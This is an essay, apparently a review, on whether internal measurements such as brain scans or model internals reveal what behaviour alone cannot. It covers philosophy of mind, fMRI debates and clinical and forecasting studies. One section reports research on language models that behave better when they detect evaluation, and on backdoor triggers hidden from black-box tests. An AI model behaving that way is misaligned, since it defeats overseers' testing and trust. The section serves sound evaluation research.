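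Nobody could build Block's machine. If there were ten sensible choices for each word in a 100-word conversation, the programmers would have to store 10^100 conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. So we can rule out a complete lookup table in any real system from its behaviour and size, without looking inside. This doesn't refute Block, whose argument only requires the machine to be conceivable, but general knowledge about a system can exclude mechanisms that behaviour alone leaves open.

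The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami replied in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows it isn't intelligent. He compares the machine to a suitor who recites love poetry that someone else is whispering to him. The suitor is repeating lines rather than composing them, which is a different kind of behaviour.

But a listener who can't hear the whispering can't tell which of the two is happening. In another essay, Block points out that the movements of someone throwing a ball might, with a different mental cause, be a dance to get ants off. Descriptions such as "throwing" and "repeating" already include a claim about what produced the behaviour. Ben-Yami can call the machine's output repetition only because Block has told us how the machine works.

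### Whether a hidden difference matters

A behaviourist can accept that two different mechanisms might produce identical behaviour and still ask why it matters which one a system has. Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who wrote that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to speaking a language, we could say it knows the language as rightly as we say a person does, even if its inner workings were entirely different. On this view, a difference in mechanism may not matter if it never affects what the system does or would do in other circumstances.

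Anderson had some sympathy with this. He endorsed the feeling that the distinction between two models becomes "almost meaningless" once they match step for step.

This is a good answer for people who care only about results. A shopkeeper who uses a model to add up bills has no reason to care whether it carries the one, provided the totals are always right. Someone who wants to know how the model adds, whether or not the mechanism affects the totals, needs a better answer.

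The condition that a difference "never shows" is also harder to meet than it sounds. Two adding machines might give identical answers to every sum, then make different mistakes after someone removes a part. A behaviourist could count those mistakes as behaviour too, but researchers have to intervene inside the machines to observe them. Nobody has seen everything an undamaged system would do, either.

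### What a finite set of tests leaves open

In 1956 Edward Moore proved a theorem about machines that have a finite number of internal states and respond to each input according to the state they are in. For any such machine and any experiment on it, there is another machine that gives the same results in that experiment but different results in some other one. For example, if you press a button 1,000 times and a green light comes on each time, the machine may always show green, or it may count to 1,000 and then show red.

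Unlike Anderson's and Block's rival mechanisms, Moore's do differ in behaviour, so a behaviourist can't dismiss the difference between them as one that never shows.

Moore's rival machine may need more internal states than the original, because it has to keep count. If testers know the largest number of states a machine could have, and can restart it as often as they like, they can work out all its future behavior by trying every input sequence up to a certain length. This is impossible in practice with a language model because there are far too many possible inputs, even though the model's size is known.

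Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a similar result about testing whether a model has the aims its developers intended. Santos-Grueiro makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees the model's behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
- The model can respond to clues about whether someone is evaluating it.
- At least two different sets of aims would produce the same behaviour in every tested interaction but different behaviour elsewhere.

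If the two sets of aims produce the same behaviour in every tested interaction, they give the same probability to every result the evaluator could record, so no behavioural test limited to those interactions can show which set the model has.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an imaginary agent that has to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has blue guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. An agent that takes a dangerous shortcut whenever the rails are missing would pass every test. Removing the rails from some tests would expose this behavior, but running more tests with rails would not.

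The theorem assumes that two such sets of aims exist, and this assumption already contains much of the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro describes the theorem as conditional, not a universal proof of impossibility. To show that the assumption can hold, the paper includes a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, trained to comply whenever its input contains explicit signs of an evaluation. It complied less reliably when the signs were only implicit. This shows that ordinary training methods can create such a model, but not that developers are likely to create one by accident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more worrying in that respect, because it behaved better when it recognised a test.

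The same paper also proves that a model can behave differently in tests and in real use only if its input contains some information about whether it is being tested. This should encourage people who design behavioural tests, but the tests have to be very realistic. If the input carries just 0.005 nats of this information, the probability of some action could differ by up to ten percentage points between tests and real use.

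Santos-Grueiro concludes that evaluators need information beyond inputs and outputs. But evidence from inside a model can be incomplete in the same way as evidence from its behaviour. If researchers record activations only during tests, they may miss the activity that leads to misbehaviour elsewhere. The model's weights determine how it will respond to every input, but researchers can't yet read that from them. Santos-Grueiro says it is still an open problem to show that a particular internal feature corresponds to reliably good behaviour and not to something that holds only under test conditions.

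### A fault that appears once in 10,000 inputs

An invented example shows how much an imperfect internal test could help. Suppose testers start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden fault that makes it fail on 1 input in 10,000. They try 1,000 random inputs, and the model passes every time.

If the fault is present, the chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. A model without the fault always passes. The clean record is therefore almost as likely with the fault as without it, so it lowers the probability of the fault only from 50% to 47.5%.

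The testers then use an internal test that detects 80% of faulty models and gives a false alarm for 10% of sound ones. A faulty model is eight times as likely as a sound one to test positive, and a sound model is 4.5 times as likely as a faulty one to test negative.

| Evidence so far | Probability of the fault |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 1,000 passes | 47.5% |
| 1,000 passes, then a positive internal test | 88% |
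| 1,000 passes, then a negative internal test | 17% |

The internal test is far from redundant here, even though it is wrong fairly often. But the result depends heavily on the starting odds. If only 1 model in 100 had such a fault, a positive result after the same 1,000 passes would raise the probability of a fault to just 7%.

The testers also need to know the test's error rates. They could estimate these on planted-behaviour models, which researchers train to have a known hidden rule or aim. But an accidental fault may look different inside the model from a planted one, and the real detection rate could then be much lower than 80%.

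A behaviourist could answer that the testers should run more tests. About 16,000 passes in a row would lower the probability of the fault to 17%, the same as 1,000 passes and a negative internal test. Running 16,000 tests may well be feasible for a language model, but it would not be for a human volunteer. Even that many tests would reveal almost nothing about a fault that appears once in a billion inputs.

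*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes this point in general terms for models that respond to a trigger rare in tests but common in real use. No black-box method can reliably estimate the risk when the number of tests multiplied by the chance that any one of them contains the trigger is small. In the example above, this product is 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 0.1. The paper also shows, under a standard assumption in cryptography, that someone with a secret key could set off unsafe behaviour that no practical black-box test would find without the key.

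Testers who get a positive internal result can use it to decide where to search. If they then find an input that makes the model fail, they no longer need the internal test to show that the fault exists.

In this example, the value of the internal test depends on what the auditor is trying to predict. An auditor who learned for certain that the model had the fault, but not what triggered it, would still do best to predict that the model will handle the next input correctly. That prediction would be right 9,999 times in 10,000, and the auditor would have made it without the test, so the test doesn't improve accuracy on the next input. But a faulty model that handled a million requests a day would fail about 100 times a day, so its developers would have good reason to want the test.

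## Whether brain scans can decide between psychological theories

In 1978 John Anderson argued that behaviour alone could not show whether the mind stores an image as a picture or as a description, though he thought decisive data about the brain might settle the question. Researchers have since scanned many thousands of people, but psychologists still disagree about whether any scan has supported one theory of how the mind works over another that fits the same behaviour.

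### Coltheart's challenge

The psychologist Max Coltheart claimed in 2006 that no imaging study had decided between psychological theories, and he invited brain imagers to prove him wrong. Roskies (2009), in *Brain-Mind and Structure-Function Relationships*, sets out Coltheart's test. It requires two theories that describe only mental processes. One has to predict a particular pattern of brain activity, and the other has to predict that the pattern won't appear. A scan then has to show which prediction is right. Coltheart asked only for a result that made one theory more plausible than the other, not for proof.

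Several researchers offered examples, and Coltheart rejected each of them. John Jonides and colleagues pointed to scans of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds. Different parts of the brain were active for verbal and for spatial information, which seemed to support the theory that the mind has a separate system for each. Coltheart argued that the theory would have survived even if the same parts had been active both times, because two mental systems could share one area of the brain. He concluded that the scans could not support the theory, since neither result could have counted against it.

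Coltheart's *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?* (2013) argues that data that fit a theory support it only if the experiment could have produced a result that contradicted it. Coltheart calls ignoring this condition the consistency fallacy. The mistake seems to be common. Tressoldi's *Using functional neuroimaging to test theories of cognition* (2012), which Coltheart co-wrote, surveyed fMRI studies published in eight journals from 2007 to 2011. According to Mather, Cacioppo and Kanwisher's *How fMRI Can Inform Cognitive Theories* (2013), the survey found that 89% of the studies aimed to locate a mental process and only 11% aimed to test a theory. About half of the studies that tested a theory committed the consistency fallacy.

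Coltheart's rule is slightly too strict, as Chatham (2013) shows in *The consistency fallacy and failures of theory embellishment*. A theory that makes no prediction about a scan can still gain or lose support if its rival makes one. Suppose theory A gives a 50% chance that two tasks will activate the same area, and theory B gives an 80% chance. If they do, the odds shift towards B by a factor of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. If they don't, the odds shift towards A by a factor of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, even though no result could have contradicted A.

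So the working memory scans might have supported separate systems if someone had defended the theory that a single system occupies a single brain area. Coltheart says nobody had. Chatham agrees that a scan doesn't help when all the possible results are equally likely under each theory.

### The step from mind to brain

Roskies argues that nobody could pass Coltheart's test as he stated it. A theory about mental processes alone can't predict activity in any part of the brain without an added assumption about how the two are connected.

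In one of the rejected examples, Carlo Umiltà compared two theories of attention. One is that the same mental system is at work when you choose to look at something and when a sudden flash catches your eye, and the other is that these are separate systems. Umiltà cited scans in which the two kinds of attention involved different brain networks. Coltheart answered that this was a discovery about the brain, not the mind. Roskies replies that it is also evidence about the mind if we make the bridging assumption that activity in different brain areas makes different mental processes more likely. Coltheart had little reason to refuse this assumption, because he had said he accepted that mental functions map onto the brain in some systematic way.

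In 2004 he had taken a harder line, writing that you can't learn anything serious about a computer's software from its hardware, however much you know about the hardware. The comparison with the brain is weak because the same chip can run almost any program, while damage to one part of a brain often disrupts some abilities and spares others.

The psychologist Mike Page sided with Coltheart. In *What can't functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?* (2006), he objects that activity in different brain areas need not reflect different processes. High and low notes activate different parts of the auditory cortex, but psychologists don't conclude that people detect them in different ways. An area can also be active without contributing to the task. The fMRI signal mainly reflects an area's input and internal processing, not its output, so the signal might rise while the rest of the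 brain is suppressing that area.

Page imagines receiving a spreadsheet that lists each mental stage in producing a word beside the brain area responsible for it. The next day the sender apologises that the columns were misaligned and attaches a corrected version. Page says the correction would not change your understanding of how people produce words. That is true if you are already sure of the list of stages. But if the corrected version put two supposedly separate stages in exactly the same area, you might reasonably wonder whether they were separate.

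Page's most serious objection is that few psychological theories are detailed enough to predict a scan. A theory that detailed would probably also make new predictions about behaviour, which psychologists could test without a scanner. Page may often be right, but Anderson showed that some rival theories could keep making the same behavioural predictions however much detail psychologists added.

Coltheart applies his standard to his own theory of reading. He thinks people have one mental route for looking up whole words, which they need for irregular spellings such as "yacht", and another for sounding out letters, which they need for invented words such as "shup". He does not count scans that show two active areas as support for this theory, because it allows the two routes to lie close together or even intermingle in the brain, and because both routes are active whatever a person reads.

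The assumption that each brain area has one function has also become harder to defend. De Brigard and Gessell, in *The mirage of big-data phrenology*, describe growing evidence that many mental functions share areas and that each function uses several areas. Researchers have linked the hippocampus, for example, to forming memories, navigating and imagining how past events might have gone differently.

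The psychologist Richard Henson defends a weaker assumption, that a mental process doesn't move to a different brain area between two conditions of the same experiment. His paper *What can functional neuroimaging tell the experimental psychologist?* (2005) treats systematic mapping as a working hypothesis that nobody can prove independently and researchers should judge by how well the field does.

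Scans can also test a theory that doesn't predict where activity will occur. *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models* points out that theories nearly always specify which processes a task uses, and therefore which tasks should produce similar scans. Its models used experts' lists of those processes to predict activity for tasks that were not in their training data, with accuracy that varied between tasks.

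### Remembering and knowing

The main example in Henson (2006), *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, is recognition memory. People study a list of words and later pick them out from a longer list. For each word they recognise, they answer "remember" if they recall some detail of seeing it, or "know" if it only seems familiar. On one theory, memories differ only in strength, and people answer "remember" when a memory is strong enough. On another, recollection and familiarity are two distinct processes. Henson explains that behavioural experiments had failed to decide between the theories because both could account for the results.

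Henson reasoned that if the memories differed only in strength, the same areas should be more active for stronger memories. When his team scanned volunteers, the posterior cingulate, an area towards the back of the brain, was more active for "remember" answers, while an area in the right frontal lobe was more active for "know" answers. Henson calls this kind of reasoning forward inference. It uses a difference in the pattern of activity to choose between theories, and doesn't require knowing what either area does.

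But people who find a word familiar without recalling any details may also check their answer more carefully. In a second study, the team asked volunteers how confident they were. The right frontal area was more active when they were unsure, whether they had judged the word old or new. This suggests that the area was probably involved in checking. A defender of the theory that memories differ only in strength could now explain both scans by adding a checking step.

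Henson's 2006 reply to Coltheart cites later studies that took account of checking and still found that familiarity and recollection involve different brain areas. He thinks these studies favour two memory processes. Page objects that Donaldson, a leading defender of the rival theory, never denied that people sometimes recollect details. Donaldson denied only that "remember" and "know" answers capture the distinction. The scans therefore give some support to the idea of two kinds of memory, but much less to the claim that people rely on both when they choose between those answers.

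Tim Shallice made a related argument by comparing scans with studies of brain damage. Some patients have more trouble speaking than understanding speech, and others have the opposite problem. Psychologists call this a double dissociation and take it as evidence of two separate processes. Shallice's *Functional imaging and neuropsychology findings* (2003) argues that opposite patterns of activity in a scan can support the same conclusion.

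In the scans Shallice used as an example, the left frontal lobe was more active when people stored verbal memories, and the right was more active when they retrieved them. But as Page recounts, patients with damage to the right frontal lobe retrieved verbal memories normally. Shallice suggested that the activity on the right came from checking memories after retrieval. This suggestion drew on behavioural evidence that these patients tended to repeat themselves when they recalled a list.

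Henson complains that Coltheart holds brain scans to a stricter standard than behavioural evidence. Coltheart had argued that behavioural evidence settled whether people need the meaning of an irregular word to read it aloud. He cited four patients with impaired knowledge of meanings who read such words normally. Henson answered with data from 48 patients with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words mean. The more knowledge they had lost, the worse they read irregular words. He concludes that single experiments of any kind rarely decide between theories, and that a theory gains acceptance as support for it accumulates.

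### Studies that come closer to passing the test

The best of the successes that Mather and colleagues list is a 1999 experiment on attention by O'Craven, Downing and Kanwisher. Volunteers saw a transparent face on top of a house, and one of the two moved. The researchers wanted to know whether attention selects a location, a single feature such as motion, or a whole object.

The experiment measured activity in brain areas that earlier studies had shown to respond mainly to faces, to houses or to motion. When volunteers attended to the motion of the house, activity rose in the motion area and also in the house area, although the house was irrelevant to the task. If attention selected a location, activity should have risen as much in the face area as in the house area, because the face and house were in the same place. If it selected a single feature, activity should have risen only in the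 motion area. Of the three theories, only the theory that attention selects whole objects predicted the observed result.

Behavioural evidence already supported the same conclusion. In 1984 John Duncan showed that people report two features of one object more accurately than one feature from each of two overlapping objects. The scan was valuable mainly because it showed what happened to a feature the volunteers were not asked to report.

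A study of honesty comes closer to Coltheart's problem of rival theories that fit the same behaviour. Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton gave people a chance to win money by lying about whether they had correctly predicted a coin toss. Those who told the truth might have been resisting temptation, or might not have felt any. When the honest participants had a chance to cheat, they showed no more activity in areas associated with self-control, or anywhere else, than when they had no such chance. The dishonest participants did show extra activity in the self-control areas.

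This favours the theory that the honest people weren't tempted, at least in this task. A missing signal is usually weak evidence, but the activity in the dishonest group suggests the scanner could have detected an effort at self-control. The conclusion still depends on the assumption that resisting temptation would have activated those areas.

Psychologists can also use scans to form new predictions about behaviour. Several teams found that imagining the future activates much the same brain network as remembering the past. This network works less well in older people, so researchers predicted that older people would also imagine the future in less detail. A behavioural experiment in 2008 confirmed the prediction. Psychologists might have made the same prediction without a scanner, though, since in 1985 Endel Tulving had described a patient with amnesia who could not imagine his own future.

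The neuroscientist Cathy Price also thinks scans have changed theories. Many models of reading include a stage that handles only written text. In *The evolution of cognitive models*, Price (2018) reports that in more than 50 experiments on reading she never found a brain area dedicated to such a stage. Other researchers describe an area that responds more strongly to words than to other images. But Price's results agree with her earlier review of 100 years of reports on patients who had supposedly lost only the ability to read, in which she found that these patients typically had trouble naming objects or colours as well.

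### The dispute about mental images

The argument about mental images, which Anderson thought behaviour couldn't settle, became the best-known test of what scans can do. Stephen Kosslyn argued that mental images are depictive, meaning that each part of the image stands for a part of the object, and distances between the parts correspond to distances on the object. Zenon Pylyshyn thought people imagine things using the same kind of abstract descriptions they use for other thoughts.

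Kosslyn found that people who memorise a map take longer to shift their attention between two places on the imagined map when the places are further apart, as we would expect if they were scanning a picture. Pylyshyn replied that people know it takes longer to look across a greater distance, and that they reproduce the delay when asked to imagine looking. Both theories therefore fit the response times.

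Kosslyn turned to the early visual cortex, at the back of the brain, because it is laid out like a map. Neighbouring points in a person's view activate neighbouring points in the cortex, with the centre of the view at the very back and the edges further forward. In 1995 his group scanned people as they imagined objects at different sizes with their eyes closed. Larger imagined objects produced activity further forward, just as larger objects do when people see them.

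The activity might have been a side effect that made no difference to the task. In 1999 the group tested this by asking people to memorise patterns of stripes, then close their eyes and compare them, for example by judging which stripes were longer. Early visual cortex was active during the task. The researchers then used magnetic pulses to disrupt it before people did the task again. People did worse than after a sham treatment, whether they compared the stripes from memory or while looking at them.

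Pylyshyn accepted that imagery might use the visual system, but denied that this settled the format of the images. A computer can store a written description of a house on a chip whose memory cells form a grid, and the description doesn't become a picture. To show that images are depictive, researchers would need evidence that the mind uses the layout of the cortex, for example by reading a distance from it. Pylyshyn also pointed out that the map in the cortex is flat and moves with the eyes, while people can imagine scenes that have depth and stay still when their eyes move.

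The magnetic stimulation study therefore answers the objection about side effects but not the one about format. The 1995 result is more relevant to format, because a theory of abstract descriptions gives no particular reason to expect activity to move forward as an imagined object grows. By Chatham's reasoning, the result favours Kosslyn, but it doesn't show that people use the position of the activity to judge size.

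Later scans show that early visual cortex can carry specific information about things that are no longer in view. Mather and colleagues describe a 2009 study in which people saw a coloured grating and had to remember either its colour or the angle of its lines for ten seconds. During the delay, the researchers could identify the remembered colour or angle from activity in the primary visual cortex, but they could not identify the feature that people did not need to remember.

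Most researchers now accept that imagery uses parts of the visual system, but they still disagree about whether it needs early visual cortex and whether the images are depictive. In 2015 Joel Pearson and Kosslyn prematurely declared the debate over, arguing that the brain uses depictive representations as well as other kinds. A 2021 meta-analysis by Alfredo Spagna and colleagues found that imagery consistently activated an area in the left temporal lobe but not early visual cortex, and some patients with severe damage to early visual cortex still report vivid images.

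Mather and colleagues are more positive. They cite a review by Anthony Greenwald of 13 prominent controversies in psychology, only one of which he judged clearly resolved. They say that brain imaging resolved it, and cite two papers on mental rotation from Kosslyn's group as support. In one, magnetic pulses to the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand slowed people's judgments about rotated pictures of hands. This suggests that people sometimes do the task by imagining turning their own hand, but it does not show that mental images are depictive.

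### Working backwards from activity to a mental process

The attention experiment and the honesty study both used reverse inference, since the researchers treated activity in certain areas as a sign of a mental process. How far we should trust such an inference depends on Bayes' rule:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

The left side is the probability that the process is occurring, given that the area is active. On the right, P(activity | process) is how often the process activates the area, P(process) is how likely the process was before the scan, and P(activity) is how often the area is active for any reason. If many other processes activate the same area, P(activity) is high and the activity is only weak evidence that the process is occurring.

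In 2006, Russell Poldrack used a database of published imaging results to estimate how well activity in Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe long associated with speech, indicates that someone is using language. The area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5%), so activity was about 2.3 times as likely with language as without it. Someone who initially put the chance that a task involved language at 50% should raise it to 69% after seeing the activity.

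This is weak evidence, even though it comes from one of the most famous links between a brain area and a mental ability. Language made up 27% of the comparisons in the database, and if we use that as the starting estimate instead, the activity raises the probability only to 45%.

Frito-Lay inferred guilt about crisps from activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which was a weaker inference because so many processes activate that area. Cao and Reimann (2020), in *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience*, tabulate more than 50 studies of consumers, which variously link the anterior cingulate to mental conflict, reward, bodily arousal and understanding meaning.

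Suppose that guilt activates the area 60% of the time and that other reactions to a crisp packet activate it 30% of the time. If the company had first thought it 20% likely that shiny packets made women feel guilty, the scan should have raised that probability to only 33%. These figures are invented, but the company needed estimates like them to interpret its scan. It could also have asked women how they felt about the packets, or sold both kinds and compared sales. Cao and Reimann similarly recommend combining scans with questionnaires and behavioural data.

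The attention experiment is more convincing because the brain areas it measured were much more selective. If an area responds strongly to houses and only weakly to faces, activity there is good evidence that the brain is processing a house, particularly when a house is on the screen.

### Why behaviour has to come first

All of these studies needed a good behavioural task before anyone could interpret the scans. In 2017 John Krakauer and four colleagues argued that neuroscientists had neglected this work in their enthusiasm for new ways of recording and controlling neurons. They wanted researchers to analyse a behaviour carefully and work out what the animal or person has to do to produce it before looking for the neurons responsible. They cited the vision scientist David Marr, who compared studying only neurons to understand perception to studying only feathers to understand how birds fly.

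Their argument applies to interventions as well as scans. Switching off a group of neurons may stop a behaviour, which shows that the behaviour depends on them but not what they contribute to it. Parada and Rossi (2018) agree in *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Psychology Need?* that describing the parts of a system and disturbing them one at a time is not enough. They compare neuroscience to an earlier period in biology, when researchers treated the cell as a "bag of enzymes" and expected to understand it by listing its contents.

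Krakauer and colleagues give the example of Parkinson's disease, which makes people move slowly. One explanation was that patients slow down to stay accurate. In a 2007 experiment, Krakauer and two other researchers asked patients and healthy people to reach for targets at set speeds. At the same speed, the patients were as accurate as the healthy people, but they needed more attempts to make enough movements at the required speed. The researchers concluded that patients can move quickly and accurately but are unconsciously reluctant to make the effort. Without this experiment, a neuroscientist recording from patients' brains might have spent years looking for the cause of an inaccuracy that the patients didn't have.

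## Whether brain measurements predict what behaviour does not

A brain scan is more likely to improve on predictions from behaviour when there is little behaviour to observe. A psychologist can test volunteers for hours, but a doctor may have almost no behaviour to assess in an unresponsive patient.

### Patients who can't respond

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who was still in a vegetative state five months after a severe brain injury. Patients in this state are awake at times but show no sign of awareness. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes how the researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Each request produced its own pattern of brain activity, similar to that in healthy volunteers.

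Doctors now call this cognitive motor dissociation, meaning that a patient follows commands mentally but not through visible movement. According to *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients*, the first large study found it in about 10% of patients with a vegetative diagnosis. Researchers have since looked for it at the bedside with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp.

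*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study so far. Six centres gave 353 adults a standard bedside examination and at least one test of whether they could follow commands in a scanner or during EEG. Of the 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) passed a brain test.

| Bedside examination | Patients | Passed a scan or EEG test |
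|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Some signs of awareness, but no response to commands | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Visible response to commands, or intelligible speech | 112 | 43 (38%) |

The patients in the second row might, for example, follow an object with their eyes. *Can she hear me?*, a later overview, says that up to one in four patients with a vegetative diagnosis may follow commands mentally, but that figure includes these patients. Among patients whose behaviour showed no sign of awareness, the figure was one in five.

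A negative result proves little, because 69 of the 112 patients in the last row also failed the brain tests. These tests are harder than the bedside ones because a patient has to understand the instruction, remember it and keep following it for several minutes. Even among healthy volunteers, detection rates ranged from 70% to 100% across the centres' methods. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient can follow commands. If the test detects 38% of patients who can and never gives a false alarm, a failed test should lower that chance only to 38%.

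A positive result is much stronger evidence. A few minutes of sustained activity is hard to explain as an automatic reaction to the word "tennis", and the centres set strict statistical thresholds to keep false alarms rare. Some caution is still needed because the scan and EEG results agreed hardly more often than expected by chance, and the rate of positive results ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another. Among patients with no visible response who had both tests, 46% passed at least one, compared with 18% of those who had only a scan and 13% of those who had only EEG. Bodien and colleagues think that using both methods detects more patients, but adding a second test also raises the chance of a false alarm.

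Earlier studies found that patients who passed tended to recover faster and were doing better a year after the injury, which we would not expect if most of the positive results were false. Age and type of injury may explain part of that difference, since in Bodien's sample the patients who passed were younger and more often had injuries from accidents or blows than from strokes or cardiac arrest.

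### Forecasting what other people will do

A company can ask volunteers whether they would buy a new product, but the answers may mislead because other people will be paying. Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, tested whether volunteers' brain activity predicts a market better than their choices do. Thirty people lay in a scanner and decided whether to contribute to each of 36 documentary films raising money on the website Kickstarter. Each had $5 to spend, and the researchers carried out one of each person's decisions, chosen at random. After the scan, the volunteers rated how much they liked each project and how likely it was to succeed.

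Weeks later, half of the 36 projects had reached their funding targets. A model based on the volunteers' choices and ratings classified the outcomes with 52.9% accuracy, which was not reliably better than chance. A model based on activity in a few brain areas chosen in advance reached 59.1%, and one that used the whole brain reached 67%. The useful area was the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain associated with anticipating rewards. In a second experiment, with 32 people and another 36 projects, accuracy was 55.8% for the behavioural model and 61.1% for the model based on the chosen brain areas.

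Behaviour predicted the volunteers' own choices far better than the brain data did. Their ratings were 86.4% accurate, compared with 57.8% for the chosen brain areas, and adding the brain data to the ratings did not improve the predictions. The comparison somewhat favours the ratings, because people may say they like a project more after agreeing to pay for it.

Genevsky and colleagues explain the difference by proposing that a choice begins with a quick emotional reaction that many people share. They suggest that people then weigh more personal considerations, which affect their own decisions but don't predict other people's well. In both experiments, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area associated with this later weighing, helped predict the volunteers' choices but not market outcomes.

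The forecasts are less impressive than they sound, because each experiment had only 36 projects. In the first, 59.1% accuracy means about 21 correct forecasts, and 52.9% means about 19. In the second, 22 of the 36 projects failed, so someone who predicted failure every time would also have been right 61% of the time. The researchers compared the model's accuracy with 50%, which is a fair baseline only if they first balanced the numbers of successes and failures. They describe doing this only for the volunteers' own choices.

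In the first experiment, the type of picture used to illustrate a project also predicted whether it reached its target. Of the projects illustrated with faces, 83% succeeded, compared with 50% of those with text and 17% of those with places. Predicting success for faces and failure for places, and guessing the rest, would have been right about 72% of the time, better than any of the brain models. This comparison is unfair to the brain models because nobody knew the rule beforehand, and the researchers report that their results held after they took the type of picture into account. But a forecaster deciding whether to pay for a scanner would want to compare its predictions with those based on simple facts about the projects, as well as those based on the volunteers' choices.

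*Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* (Genevsky, Tong and Knutson, 2025) used brain data from two earlier experiments to forecast the choices of two new internet samples, one of 2,956 people considering crowdfunding projects and one of 992 considering online videos. Activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast the choices of both samples. The scanned volunteers' own choices reliably forecast only the crowdfunding choices of the quarter of the internet sample most like them in age and other characteristics. For that quarter, behaviour explained 19% of the variation between projects and brain activity explained 21%. A company might therefore forecast nearly as well from behaviour alone by recruiting volunteers who resemble its customers, although this would not have helped with the videos.

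Two of the same researchers were involved and they reused existing scans, so this is not an independent replication. *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data* reports a similar result with a different method. Viewers' EEG signals correlated at 0.66 with the amounts entrepreneurs raised, compared with 0.46 for the viewers' own predictions. But the statistics imply there were only about 14 sales pitches, too few to show that one correlation is really higher than the other.

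### When there is plenty of behaviour

Psychologists who study differences in intelligence or mental health can test and question people directly. In brain-wide association studies, they look for brain features that correlate with these differences. For example, they might check whether people score higher on a reasoning test if activity in two particular brain areas tends to rise and fall together.

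Marek and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, examined brain scans of about 50,000 people from three large collections. In the most carefully cleaned data, from 3,928 children, the median correlation between one brain feature and one psychological or demographic measure was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The largest correlation that held up in new data was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variance.

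The median brain-imaging study has about 25 participants. At that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant, which is 2.5 times the largest correlation that Marek and colleagues could replicate. A study that small can therefore detect a real association only by greatly overestimating it. The team also found that two groups of 25 from the same population could give opposite results by chance. Researchers would need about 9,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting even the strongest 1% of associations, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

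Predictions improve when researchers combine many brain features. The best predictions had a correlation of 0.39 with a measure of acquired knowledge, accounting for about 15% of its variance.

These findings don't apply to every kind of brain imaging. Marek and colleagues exclude studies of brain damage or interventions, and studies that compare the same person under different conditions. Owen's team needed only one patient because they compared her brain activity during two tasks.

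Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, objected that replicable results do not always require thousands of people. They combined many features and used a different statistical method on data from about 1,000 young adults, all scanned on the same machine. Samples of between 75 and 500 people were enough for five of the six characteristics they tested. In response, Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to the larger and more varied sample of children. Only 31% of the associations replicated with 1,000 people, 14% with 500 and none with 75. The two teams agree that a few of the strongest associations need fewer people, but the second result suggests that most need thousands.

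Researchers can also reduce the number of participants they need by choosing them carefully. *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* reports that the link between age and grey matter volume could be replicated with fewer than 100 people if most were near the youngest and oldest ages in the sample, compared with about 200 if most were near the middle. Choosing participants this way makes an association easier to detect, but it does not make the scan better at predicting an average person's score.

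Even an association that replicates may add nothing to cheaper information. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues note that scores on the thinking tests in this debate correlated with each other at 0.37 on average. A person's score on one test could therefore predict their score on another about as well as the best predictions from brain scans do.

*Individual characteristics outperform resting-state fMRI for the prediction of behavioral phenotypes* (Omidvarnia, Sasse and colleagues, 2024) used brain activity at rest to predict the reasoning, processing speed and memory of 20,000 British adults. Age, gender and the volume of the skull's interior predicted these better than brain activity did, at every sample size. According to the paper's summary, combining the scans with these facts sometimes helped, but in the detailed results the three facts alone did best. The volume measurement also came from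 a scan, though it does not measure brain activity.

*Predictive performance of lifestyle-informed multimodal brain features for cognition* (Zhang, Bittner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict 13 cognitive scores in 774 older adults. The main model used brain features associated with lifestyle. It did best on memory for shapes, explaining 12–13% of the variance. Adding age, sex and education raised this to 21–23%, but that increase doesn't show how much the brain features would add to those three alone. None of the models reliably predicted scores four years later.

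Scans are more promising when the brain has been injured. In *A comparison of clinical, lesion-based and connectome-based models of post-stroke depression*, a clinical model based on sex, a test of thinking ability, social deprivation and patients' own early reports of depression explained 23% of the variance in depression after a stroke. Each type of imaging data explained less than 10% on its own, but adding several types to the clinical model raised the total to almost 32%. Testing incremental validity requires comparing the clinical model with and without imaging data, but researchers often leave this comparison out. *Limited research investigating the value of MRI in predicting future cognitive morbidity*, a review of research on children who had survived brain tumours, found no study that properly tested whether early scans improved on known risk factors.

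### Whether actions speak louder than images

In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court barred the death penalty for murders committed at age 16 or 17. Opponents of these executions had pointed to evidence that the frontal cortex, which contributes to judgment and self-control, is still maturing at that age. Critics of brain imaging reply that most people can recognise a teenage defendant's immaturity without a scan.

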